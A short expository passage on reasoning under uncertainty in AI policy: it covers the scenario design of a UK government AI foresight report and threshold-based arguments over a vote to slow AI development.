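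A writer can avoid the issue by claiming only that something might happen. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office, GO-Science, published in June 2026, describes five futures that are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities could not add up to 100 per cent. The scenarios also leave out any response from the British government, because officials are meant to use them to test possible policies. This removes one restoring force, so the scenarios can't show whether a change would last once the government reacted.

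Someone recommending a decision also has to estimate how much time it would gain, because a vote to slow down is worth much less if it gains two months than if it gains two years. The most useful numbers are often the ones at which the recommendation changes. With the nearest rival two months behind, the October vote is more likely than not to gain at least a year as long as the expected number of disasters stays below about 0.83 a year. Two people who disagree about the vote can then argue about whether the true rate is above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on the rate itself.
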